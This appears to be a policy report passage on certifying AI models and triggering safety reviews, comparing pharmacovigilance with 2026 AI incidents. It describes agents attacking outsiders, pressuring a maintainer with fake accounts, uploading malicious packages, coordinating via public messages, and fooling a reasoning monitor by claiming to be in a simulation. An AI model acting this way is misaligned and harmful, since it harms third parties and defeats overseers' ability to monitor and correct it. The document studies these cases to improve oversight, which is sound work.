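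A larger test that allows a few failures works much better. With 100 trials and up to four failures allowed, a model that fails 10% of the time passes only 2.4% of the time, while a model that fails 1% of the time triggers a false alarm in about one test in 300. Running twenty such tests every month would produce less than one false alarm a year on average. The assessor has to run more than three times as many trials, but it saves the time it would have spent investigating false alarms.

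Repetition can also produce false passes. A model that fails 10% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 29 trials without a failure. If the developer can repeat the 29-trial test and submit its best result, it has a 44% chance of at least one pass in 12 attempts. The assessor should count every attempt, including any private ones whose results the developer wants to use.

Some tests compare a model's results with those from its last assessment instead of with a fixed threshold. If each of 20 such tests has a 5% false-alarm rate, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The assessor can apply a stricter standard to each test, such as 0.25%, which keeps the overall chance below 5% but misses more small changes. Or the assessor can repeat any test that shows a change, using new questions, and act only if the second result also shows a change. This cuts the false-alarm rate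 for each test from 5% to 0.25%. But if each round has an 80% chance of detecting a real change, the chance that both detect it is only 64%, so the assessor should not wait for a second result when the possible harm is catastrophic.

### The attacker who waits for the certificate

Running more trials before certification cannot protect against an attacker who does nothing until the certificate is issued. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves this for AI agents and robots, and compares the problem to cars built to meet emissions limits only during an official test.

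The theorem assumes that the attacker can interfere with the agent, perhaps by altering the information its tools return, and keeps that access after certification. It also assumes that the attacker, while inactive, leaves no trace the assessor could detect, and that the attacker can see when the assessor issues the certificate. Finally, it assumes that nobody inspects the agent afterwards and that no later event can cancel the certificate.

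Under these assumptions, an attacked agent and a sound one produce the same test results, so the assessor has to certify them equally often. Suppose the assessor certifies a sound agent with probability at least 1 − γ, and the certificate then allows H uninspected tasks. If a sound agent breaks a security rule in a share p of tasks and an attacked agent does so in a larger share v, the attacker can cause an average of at least

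H(v − p)(1 − γ)

extra violations. With 10,000 tasks, p = 1%, v = 50% and a 95% chance of certification, that is 4,655. (These numbers are invented.) The number of trials before certification doesn't appear in the formula. A stricter test helps only if it also refuses certificates to more sound agents.

Singh tested the idea with a simulated banking agent. After each of 48 successful assessments, the agent did the same four tasks with and without an attack. It broke security rules in 96 of 192 attacked tasks and in none of the 191 unattacked tasks that finished. In another experiment, a language model played the attacker and received only unreliable hints about whether the assessment was over. On average, the model put the chance that the assessment had finished at 7% during the assessment and 74% afterwards, so hiding the exact certification date may not help much.

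The theorem's assumptions are strong, since few attackers could leave no trace during a long assessment and most certifying bodies can withdraw a certificate. But that power is of little use unless someone looks for reasons to use it. The theorem concerns an outside attacker, but a model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would create a similar problem.

Singh proposes continuing to count violations after certification and permanently stopping the agent once there are too many to be chance. The worst possible excess then grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks. In the invented example, a monitor with at most a 5% chance of wrongly stopping a sound agent would limit the excess to about 431, compared with an average of at least 4,655 without monitoring.

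In live trials of 24 tasks, the monitor cut violations from an average of 12 to 3.8, even though the attacker knew its rule and could see its running score. It stopped 45 of 48 attacked agents and none of the 48 sound ones. Violations fell partly because the monitor stopped work, and the agents completed only about half of their tasks. The monitor also needs a reliable record of violations, which is easier to get for forbidden bank transfers than for harmful advice. Even a single violation may be unacceptable if the harm is catastrophic.

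### Who should look, and who should be told

The developer can search for problems most easily because it has the model, versions without safeguards and records of use. But it has a reason not to look very hard, since it could lose its certificate if it finds one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a METR review of 12 developers' policies, found that seven covered full elicitation of a model's capabilities and nine covered how often to run evaluations. A certificate should therefore require scheduled retests whether or not the developer suspects a problem, and an outside assessor should run the most important ones.

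Older models are likely to get too little testing, because developers and government institutes want to test the newest system and a new attack is more impressive when it works on a flagship model. A certifying body could set aside part of each certificate fee for retesting models already in service. Developers would have to keep the certified version available, including, for approved testers, a copy without safeguards.

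Whoever finds a problem should tell the developer and the certifying body at the same time. The developer needs to know so that it can start on a fix, and telling the certifying body as well keeps the developer from delaying or disputing the finding privately. The certifying body should then warn the developers of similar models. It can usually describe the kind of weakness without explaining how to exploit it, and it can publish more once the developers have fixed the problem.

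Customers need to know which claim is in doubt and what they should switch off. Companies that don't use the model may need a warning too, because a model that can break into networks also threatens them. After the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their defences. This warning came 18 days after AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra and about two weeks after OpenAI released it.

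## How drug and device regulators detect a safety signal

A product on the market reaches far more people than any test did, so even a thorough assessor will miss some dangers. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news site, most of the main trials behind American drug approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. A drug that seriously injures one patient in 5,000 will injure about 200 people once a million have taken it, but a trial of 1,000 patients has only about an 18% chance of including such a case.

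Drug regulators collect reports of harm from ordinary use and search them for signals. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) coordinates this work, called pharmacovigilance, in the EU. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) defines a signal as information that suggests a new link between a medicine and an event, or a new aspect of a known link, and is strong enough to justify checking. A new aspect could be that a known side effect is more frequent or more severe than expected.

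### From one report to a database

If a patient develops hives after starting a new medicine, the patient or their doctor can report the reaction to the national regulator or to the company that sells the medicine. A company that receives a report must pass it on within 15 days if the reaction was serious and within 90 days otherwise. The report then enters EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected side effects.

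EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) counts about 1.77 million reports on marketed medicines in 2025. These covered about 1.13 million patients, because one case can produce several reports as more information arrives. Only about 6% of the reports came from patients in Europe through a regulator or a company.

Regulators have to record the same reaction under the same term before they can count reports of it. One doctor may write "hives" and another "urticaria", so regulators use a shared medical dictionary, MedDRA, which puts both under one term. Terms that are too narrow split a pattern into groups too small to notice, and terms that are too broad hide a rare reaction among common ones. EMA also standardises the names of medicines and removes duplicate reports, which arise when, for example, a hospital and a company both report the same patient. It checked about 203,000 pairs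 of possible duplicates in 2025.

### The reporting ratio

Nobody can read 1.77 million reports closely, so regulators use software to find products whose reports mention a particular event unusually often. They usually start with a two-by-two table, shown here with invented numbers.

| | Reports naming the event | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product | 20 (a) | 980 (b) | 1,000 |
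| All other products | 98 (c) | 48,902 (d) | 49,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the event's share of reports in the two rows:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)].

The event appears in 2% of the product's reports and 0.2% of the reports for everything else, so the ratio is 10.

A common rule requires at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-square value of at least 4. *Signal mining of botulinum toxin type A adverse events* applies this rule to American reports. Chi-square measures how far the table departs from what chance would produce, and in the example it is about 135. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) instead recommends using the lower end of the ratio's confidence interval, which falls when there are few reports. In the example the 95% interval runs from about 6 to 16, so the lower end is well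 above 1, the value expected if there were no link.

#### Why the ratio is not a risk

*Adverse event signals associated with targeted therapy plus chemotherapy in colorectal cancer* explains that the FDA's database has no count of how many patients took each drug, so nobody can calculate a risk from it. The 1,000 reports might come from 10,000 users or 10 million, and the table would look the same. A PRR of 10 therefore does not mean that the product makes the event ten times as likely, or that 2% of patients suffer it.

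The ratio can also rise when nothing has become more dangerous. If a new tablet coating had prevented the nausea behind 500 of the product's 980 other reports, the event would appear in 20 of 500 reports instead of 20 of 1,000, and the PRR would double to 20. News coverage can also raise the ratio by encouraging people to report a particular reaction.

The ratio still contains some information about risk, since EMA's statistical guidance notes that it correlates with the relative risks found in studies that follow patients. But researchers often infer more from it than it can support. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* reports that several published studies used such ratios to infer causes or calculate how often a reaction occurs, which can create unjustified alarm.

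#### Minimum counts, shrinkage and active surveillance

When very few reports are expected, even one can produce a very high ratio of observed to expected reports. For example, if the expected number of reports of a rare event for a product is 0.02, a single report is 50 times that number. A minimum report count would exclude this case. In its guidance, EMA prefers to limit false alarms by raising the minimum count rather than the ratio threshold, because a high ratio threshold could exclude real reactions whose risk the product increases only modestly.

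Shrinkage deals with the same problem more gradually. A simple version, used in *Cardiovascular toxicity profiles of immune checkpoint inhibitors with or without angiogenesis inhibitors*, adds half a report to both the observed and the expected number:

(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5).

Shrinkage reduces the single report's ratio of observed to expected reports from 50 to 2.9. It has less effect when there are more reports. In the main example, the expected number is 1,000 × 118 / 50,000 = 2.36, and the ratio falls only from 8.5 to 7.2.

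With thousands of products and events, some product-event pairs will pass any threshold by chance. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents* therefore also corrects for the number of pairs tested. EMA also guards against missing real signals. Its *Signal management* explains that the agency keeps a list of serious conditions that medicines often cause, and that staff give reports of these conditions special attention whatever the statistics show.

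Regulators can also watch for sudden increases in the number of reports about one product. An increase might be due to a bad batch, growing abuse of the drug or a new, unapproved use, but it might also be due to a product launch, a vaccination season or a newspaper story. EMA acknowledges that researchers have done little to test how well this method works.

Active surveillance supplies the number of users, which the reports lack. Researchers take a defined group of patients, often from health records, and count the events among them whether or not anyone reported a problem. If 40 of 100,000 users had the event and 10 of 100,000 similar patients on another treatment did, the researchers could estimate that the drug's users faced four times the risk. They would still have to consider whether the two groups differed in other ways. These studies take longer and cost more than searching a database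 of reports, so it makes sense to use the reports to decide what to study.

### From signal to decision

A person then has to decide whether the pattern is worth pursuing. In validation, EMA or a national regulator checks whether the product's label already mentions the reaction, whether the reaction began after the patient took the medicine and whether something else could explain it. Particularly useful evidence comes from patients who recovered when they stopped the medicine and fell ill again when they restarted it.

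A designated national expert has 30 days to confirm that the signal deserves a full discussion. A confirmed signal goes to EMA's Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), which decides how urgent it is. If PRAC needs more data, the company normally has two months to supply them and the committee has another two to assess them. The process can therefore take about five months, or longer if PRAC asks for data more than once.

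Urgent problems follow a faster route. A company that concludes a problem needs urgent attention must notify the regulators within three working days, and the regulators can restrict the medicine before the full assessment is complete. EMA asks companies to reserve this route for urgent problems so that less serious ones do not overload it.

Most potential signals go no further than validation. In 2025 EMA reviewed 1,201 in detail. It closed 894 and sent 33 to PRAC, and others remained open. National regulators sent PRAC another 27. Of those 60 signals, 26 led to a change in the product information, 12 needed only routine monitoring, 21 were still open at the end of the year, and one led to a referral, a formal EU review that can end in restriction or withdrawal. RAPS reports a similar pattern for PRAC's first six years, when more than 26,000 potential signals produced 563 validated ones.

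The outcomes varied widely in importance. The label of the cancer drug afatinib must now mention eyelash growth. For the antipsychotic clozapine, PRAC's review of new evidence about a dangerous loss of white blood cells led to a revised label and a letter to doctors. The referral concerned a live vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, and came after some elderly people needed hospital treatment.

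From 2018 the EU required some companies to search EudraVigilance themselves and notify regulators of signals, but this added very little. By the end of 2025 the companies had sent 61 separate notifications, of which regulators considered 13 valid and confirmed one. These figures slightly understate what the companies found, because they could report some signals through label changes or periodic reports instead. The EU has now dropped the notification requirement. This record is a reason not to rely mainly on an AI developer's own search for signals.

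### How well the system works

In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of them (32%) had a safety event, defined as a withdrawal, a new boxed warning (the FDA's most prominent kind) or a safety communication. Three of the 123 events were withdrawals. The median time from approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years.

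The rate of events was about twice as high for drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA grants on less complete evidence. A later study, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%) had a safety action after a median of 2.2 years. It also counted ordinary new warnings, so its 69% is not directly comparable with the 32%.

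These studies show that regulators keep learning about drugs long after approval, but the studies can't show how many dangers regulators missed. A high rate of new warnings could mean either that the original assessments were poor or that the monitoring was good.

Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, found that the best evidence behind 71% of withdrawals was case reports, which describe individual patients. The median time from the first published report of an adverse reaction to the first withdrawal was six years overall and three years for drugs launched after 1960. Only 43 of the 462 products were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 in just one country.

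The delays were often long even when patients had died. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (2015), by the same researchers, examined drugs whose withdrawal was linked to deaths. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 38% were withdrawn in at least one country within a year of the first reported death, but 47% took more than two years. The delay did not consistently shorten over time.

Some of these delays look worse in hindsight than they were. A first report may have been one ambiguous case among many, and both studies leave out drugs that had similar reports but turned out to be safe. Even so, a regulator that received several credible reports of deaths could often have suspended sales while it investigated.

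#### Rofecoxib

Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, raised the risk of heart attacks, a kind of harm that individual reports are bad at revealing. The FDA approved the drug in 1999, and many people took it for arthritis. Heart attacks are common among older people, so a doctor whose patient had one would rarely suspect the painkiller.

The evidence on rofecoxib came from trials instead. In a 2000 trial of about 8,000 patients, 0.4% of those taking rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected patients' hearts. The trial could not settle this because it had no placebo group. The FDA added the heart findings to rofecoxib's label in 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events in a placebo-controlled trial.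 Onakpoya and colleagues report that Merck's withdrawal statement referred to unpublished trial data and did not mention deaths.

A modest increase in a common harm can hurt far more people than a large increase in a rare one. A drug that doubles a 1% risk causes 10,000 extra cases per million users, while one that multiplies a risk of one in 100,000 by ten causes 90. The second drug would probably stand out in a database of reports, but the first might not.

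#### Harms that nobody reports

Most side effects never reach a regulator. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. At that rate, the 20 reports in the example would represent about 330 cases. Onakpoya and colleagues' 2016 review lists possible reasons, including forgetfulness, conflicts of interest and doctors not knowing how to report.

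The PRR would still be 10 if people failed to report 94% of every kind of event for every product. In practice, people are more likely to report a strange reaction to a new drug than a familiar one to an old drug. The ratio can therefore be too high or too low, and more data of the same kind will not correct the error.

### Medical devices

Device manufacturers in the EU must report serious incidents individually. Under Article 88 of the EU's device regulation, they must also monitor less serious incidents and report any statistically significant rise in frequency or severity that could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks. For example, if a scanner normally has four minor faults per 10,000 scans, 100,000 scans should produce about 40. The chance of 60 or more would be well below 1%, so the manufacturer should investigate even if no patient has been hurt.

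The manufacturer sets out in advance how it will measure a rise and over what period, though it could choose a test that rarely raises an alarm.

Makers of all but the lowest-risk devices also write periodic safety reports that combine complaints, corrective actions and sales figures. In the United States, the FDA can order the manufacturer of certain higher-risk devices to carry out a surveillance study. The order can specify a question, such as how often an implant fails within three years. This is useful when a few reports are worrying but cannot show how common the problem is.

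#### Recalls of devices that use AI

The FDA has cleared 1,357 devices that use AI, 78% of them in radiology, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Most are much narrower than a frontier model, but their record provides some evidence of how AI products fail in use.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall records. They found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls. About 43% of the recalls began within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for all devices cleared by the same route. They suggest that clearances could lapse unless the company supplies confirmatory data, much like a conditional authorisation for a medicine.

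The study also found that 59% of the recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years. Its count could not include software updates that companies did not label as recalls, so the true number of corrections was probably higher. An AI developer can also fix a model without disclosing the fix, which would leave outsiders with no record of the problem.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer delay. Of 903 devices, 43 (4.8%) had been recalled, after a median of 458 days, which is about as long as a typical frontier model stays in commercial service. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a clinical performance study and 7.8% for those without one, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

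Ren and colleagues also searched American incident reports and European safety notices for each device. They found nothing for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. The search may have missed reports filed under other names, but about half of the recalls seem to have come without any warning that an outsider could easily have found in these databases.

Among the recalled devices that did have reports, the most common type of problem was in how people used the device, ahead of software faults. Testing a model alone would miss many such problems. For instance, a hospital might give an image-reading system scans from a machine that the system wasn't designed to work with.

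### What carries over to AI models

Much of the drug reporting system would also work for AI. A regulator could collect reports in a common format, identify the exact model version, remove duplicates and compare one model's reports with those for others. A reporting ratio could then help it decide which complaints to investigate first.

AI investigators can often repeat a request to a model as many times as necessary, whereas a doctor cannot safely give a patient the same drug repeatedly to see whether a rash returns. One good report can therefore be enough to establish a fault in a model, if the developer has kept the version and settings involved.

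#### Counting exposures

Reports about a model would lack a denominator, as reports about a drug do. A developer that hosts its own model could supply part of it, because the developer knows how many requests it receives and could estimate how many are about a topic such as medicines. Regulators would need access to those figures, which nobody has for open-weight models.

Even a good count of requests could mislead, because a harmless question should not carry the same weight as a dangerous one. Counting how often people use a model for a particular risky task would usually be more informative.

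#### Misuse and hidden victims

Drug regulators deal with misuse. Abuse and dependence contributed to 52 of the 462 withdrawals in Onakpoya and colleagues' 2016 review. But people who abuse a drug are usually among its victims and may end up in hospital, where a doctor can report the case. A person who uses a model to write a convincing scam has good reason to hide it, and the victim who loses money may never learn that AI was involved.

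Fraud was common before chatbots existed, so a modest increase caused by a model would be hard to notice, as the extra heart attacks caused by rofecoxib were. Investigators would need to look for the increase in the developer's usage records or in crime data, because victims would rarely name a model in their reports. Fraud also differs from a drug side effect because criminals change their methods when a developer blocks them.

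#### Failures that happen together

Patients often react differently to the same drug, and new prescriptions build up gradually. A faulty model update can reach millions of people on the same day and give many of them the same bad advice. Monthly screening followed by up to five months of assessment would be much too slow for such a fault. The median delay of 4.2 years in Downing and colleagues' study is longer than the service life of any of the 38 retired models counted earlier.

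The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) would also miss a weakness that all models share. If a new jailbreak works equally well on every company's model and appears in 2% of the reports for each, every model has a PRR of 1. A regulator would have to track the total number of such reports over time as well as compare models.

#### Harms too large to wait for

Waiting for the usual three reports, which is reasonable for hives, would be reckless if a model had helped someone make a biological weapon, since the first case might kill thousands of people. EMA keeps a list of conditions that get special attention regardless of the statistics, and a certifying body should keep a similar list for harms like this. It might include credible evidence that a model gave substantial help with a weapon of mass destruction or escaped its developer's control. One such report should start a review within days,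 even if the attempt failed and nobody was hurt.

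## AI incidents and misuse as triggers

A review can start within days of a near-disaster only if someone notices the event, reports it to the right people and has a duty to act on it. Lawmakers have concentrated on reporting. Frontier developers now have deadlines for informing authorities about serious incidents, but most of the rules do not require them to reassess the model's safety.

### Who must report, and how fast

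Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The voluntary Code of Practice turns this into fixed deadlines. Under the European Commission's safety chapter, a company that has signed the Code must send the AI Office an initial report within:

- 2 days if its model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
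- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack or the theft of the model's parameters
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

The deadlines also apply if the developer only suspects that its model was reasonably likely to be responsible. The developer must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report on the root cause within 60 days after that.

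Each deadline starts on the day the developer learns that its model was involved. A developer that takes a year to discover its model's role in a cyberattack can therefore still report the attack on time.

The table compares the Code with the main laws.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Deadline | Does an incident reopen the safety assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | In force | Without undue delay | Developers have a general duty to assess and reduce risks, with no date tied to an incident |
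| Code of Practice | Voluntary | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Yes, if it materially undermines the case for the model |
| AI Act, Article 73 | For high-risk systems, whose main rules start in December 2027 or August 2028 | 2, 10 or 15 days | Partly: the provider must investigate and assess the risk, but needs no new certificate |
| California's SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
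| New York's RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | No |

California's law requires developers to report only a few kinds of incident. They must report a loss of control over a model, or the theft of its parameters, only if somebody dies or is injured. They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls, the developer must report it even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows that the catastrophic risk has materially increased. New York amended its law in 2026 to follow California's closely, with a shorter reporting deadline.

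The Code requires a developer to mention near misses only when it reports a serious incident related to them, yet a near miss can be grounds for reopening the Model Report. After a death, the developer should report to the AI Office within ten days, but the Code sets no fixed deadline for the new risk assessment. A certificate could set a deadline for starting the review as well as for sending the report.

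### How long discovery took in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 involved AI agents that attacked or misled outsiders while trying to complete a task. The delays below run from the event to its discovery, or to the first known notice if the discovery date is not public.

| Incident | Who noticed or disclosed it | Delay | What people re-examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 attacks a software project during a UK test, 25–28 July | AISI's security team, on 28 July | Up to 3 days | The test's design, then the behaviour of several models |
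| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends police a false murder tip, 18 July | Anthropic, which told the police on 7 October | 81 days | Internet access in Anthropic's own tests |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems, January | Anthropic, in August | About 7 months | Hundreds of millions of old transcripts |
| OpenAI agents attack RubyGems, a library of software, May | Outside researchers, who published on 11 September | About 4 months | Unclear |
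| OpenAI agents use an Austrian wiki as a message board | OpenAI, which confirmed it on 5 September | Unclear, but reportedly weeks | Unclear; OpenAI filed a report with the Commission |

#### The UK test

AISI tested the hacking skills of seven models on simulated networks. It deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters. In ten of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those ten were among the 43 runs that tested Mythos 5. The tenth involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

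In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI had not been monitoring the test itself, so an agent that avoided Tor might have continued for longer. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. A validity condition should record this kind of assumption.

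AISI re-examined its own procedures first. It decided that evaluators must justify internet access each time and began building monitoring that can block an agent during a test. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI also scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar cases.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) published a thorough study of the model's behaviour, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, on 23 October, 87 days after the discovery. They replayed the incident in a simulation. They took a summary of the model's work from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue.

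After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the task. But even after 16 additions, it still attacked in every replay. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 replays. Five of the six other models tested also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would do harm. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, perhaps partly because it more often suspected that somebody was testing its alignment.

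An incident with one model was therefore a good reason to examine others. Järviniemi and colleagues also advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model believed it was in a simulation. Mythos 5 had repeatedly described its real targets as simulated.

The incident would require a new review of any claim in a public product's certificate that the model stays within the limits of its task. It would not undermine a claim that the product's filters work, because AISI had switched them off. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, notes that mistaken instructions had made the test very hard, if not impossible, to solve within the rules. That partly explains the behaviour, but customers also give agents impossible tasks by mistake.

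#### Anthropic's searches

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into outside systems in three incidents during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. It found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed some transcripts. In August, while collecting material for an independent investigation by METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

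In the most worrying case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. This was an actual breach, so the Code's five-day deadline would probably apply. The attack in AISI's test failed, and it is less clear that any rule required a report of it.

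Anthropic's first explanation of the incidents was mostly wrong. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had said they were in a simulation. By September it concluded that the models were also reckless and tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue. A review that accepted the July explanation might have led the developer to fix the network settings and leave the model alone. A certifying body should therefore keep a review open until someone has tested the explanation, even if the developer fixes the immediate fault quickly.

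Anthropic tested its models in a recreated exercise, where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found that a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the PyPI attack, because the monitor also accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. A certificate that relied on this monitor would have lost part of its support. However, the cyber filters on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic sells to the public, would have blocked the three incidents the company studied in depth.

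The false police tip was much less serious. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions ruled out logging in or buying anything, but not submitting forms. The model submitted a tip about seeing someone who matched a description, although the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam.

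Philadelphia police did not know that an AI had sent the false homicide tip until Anthropic told them, which CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates to 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. Two days later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed the tip and other cases, some on US government websites. The company turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

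None of the reporting rules clearly covers a single false tip that harmed nobody. But an agent that fills in forms on random web pages could send a police force thousands of false tips, and the police might then miss a real one.

#### OpenAI's report to the Commission

According to TechSpot, OpenAI admitted in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and had compromised accounts on four other services. The wiki and RubyGems incidents became public in September. OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident on 5 September, and two days later the Commission said it had received an incident report about it, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article on a German site for software developers.

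The Commission refused to say when the report had arrived. Cornelißen notes that this matters because OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks. Outsiders need that date to judge whether OpenAI reported without undue delay. The Commission could publish when each incident happened, when the developer discovered it and when the report arrived, without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

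Even a prompt incident report gives the public little reassurance if they don't learn what happened afterwards. Buyers would need to know whether OpenAI had reopened its risk assessment and which models the new assessment covered. A certifying body could state both in one line on the certificate.

### Evidence of misuse

In most of the 2026 incidents, models exceeded their instructions, whereas in misuse a model follows the instructions of someone who intends harm.

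A developer that hosts its own model can search its records for misuse, ban the accounts responsible and publish a threat report. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic had noticed the campaign in mid-September and spent about ten days investigating it and banning accounts.

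For a certificate, how much help users got before they were banned matters more than how many were banned. The number of bans is a poor measure of safety because a developer that bans 10,000 accounts in a month may have a widely abused model, or simply a better detection team than its rivals. If the filters refused every dangerous request, the bans suggest that the safeguards work. But if one user obtained working malware over three weeks, at least one safeguard failed, even though the developer eventually banned the account. A certificate should therefore require the developer to report successful misuse to the assessor, including how long it lasted and how the developer found it.

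Outside investigators can see harm that the developer cannot. A security company may find AI-written code on a victim's computer, and police may find chat logs on a suspect's phone. The European Commission's chapter suggests that developers watch software repositories, known malware and public forums, and has them review police and media reports. Developers should also give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. Evaluators should be free to tell the certifying body about a dangerous flaw immediately, because six weeks is a long time to leave it unreported.

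The developer of an open-weight model sees almost none of this, because it has no requests to search and no accounts to ban. Criminals can also remove the model's refusals through further training, and investigators may be unable to tell which model wrote a scam email. The Code's deadlines start when the developer learns of its model's involvement, so they may never start.

A lack of misuse reports is very weak evidence that an open-weight model is safe, so the certifying body would have to rely more on retests and outside investigators. Cloud companies that host open-weight models have records of use, and a certificate could require them to report serious cases, but malicious users can avoid those companies.

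### Why one near miss can be enough

For the worst risks, a single credible near miss can be strong evidence because it would be so unusual if the model were safe. Suppose a sound model would give someone serious help with a biological weapon once in 100 years on average, while a flawed one would do so once a year. At first the assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that the model is flawed. One confirmed case in the first year raises this to about 66%. (These numbers, like the others below, are invented.)

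A single complaint about a common harm is much less informative than a single report of a rare one. If a sound model leads to 100 complaints about bad financial advice a month and a flawed one leads to 150, the assessor would expect many complaints in either case. But 150 in a month would be very unusual for a sound model, so the assessor should count complaints each month, using methods like those of drug regulators.

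Whether a reported weakness should trigger a review also depends on how much harm it could cause. Suppose a review costs $1 million and there is a 10% chance that the weakness is real. If a real weakness would create a 1% chance each year of a $100 billion disaster, the expected loss is $100 million a year, and the review is worthwhile even if it prevents only a small part of that. If a real weakness would instead cause $200,000 of ordinary losses a year, the expected loss is only $20,000 a year, and the assessor should wait for more reports.

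The near miss has to be credible. In the weapons example, suppose false but convincing reports also arrive about once every five years, whether or not the model is flawed. One unconfirmed report would then raise the chance of a flaw from 5% to only about 10%. That may still justify a review when the harm could be catastrophic, but checking the report should come first.

The assessor should also ask what prevented the harm. If a certified filter blocked the request, the near miss is partly evidence that the filter works. In the AISI case, the project's maintainer stopped the malicious code. AISI concedes that the margin was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance. A busier volunteer might have approved the code, so this near miss deserves almost as much attention as a successful attack.

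### Triggers by type of risk

A certifying body could agree on a list of triggers with the developer before issuing the certificate. The table suggests such a list for four kinds of risk. The deadlines in it are for starting a review, which may take weeks to finish.

| Risk | What should start a review | Start within | Restrict use meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | One credible case of substantial help towards a weapon, even if the attempt failed | 1 day | Yes: block the affected topics or limit them to vetted users |
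| Loss of control | One case in which a model, without instructions to do so, attacks outsiders, copies itself elsewhere or evades its monitors | 2 days | Yes: remove internet access and similar powers from agents with the same set-up |
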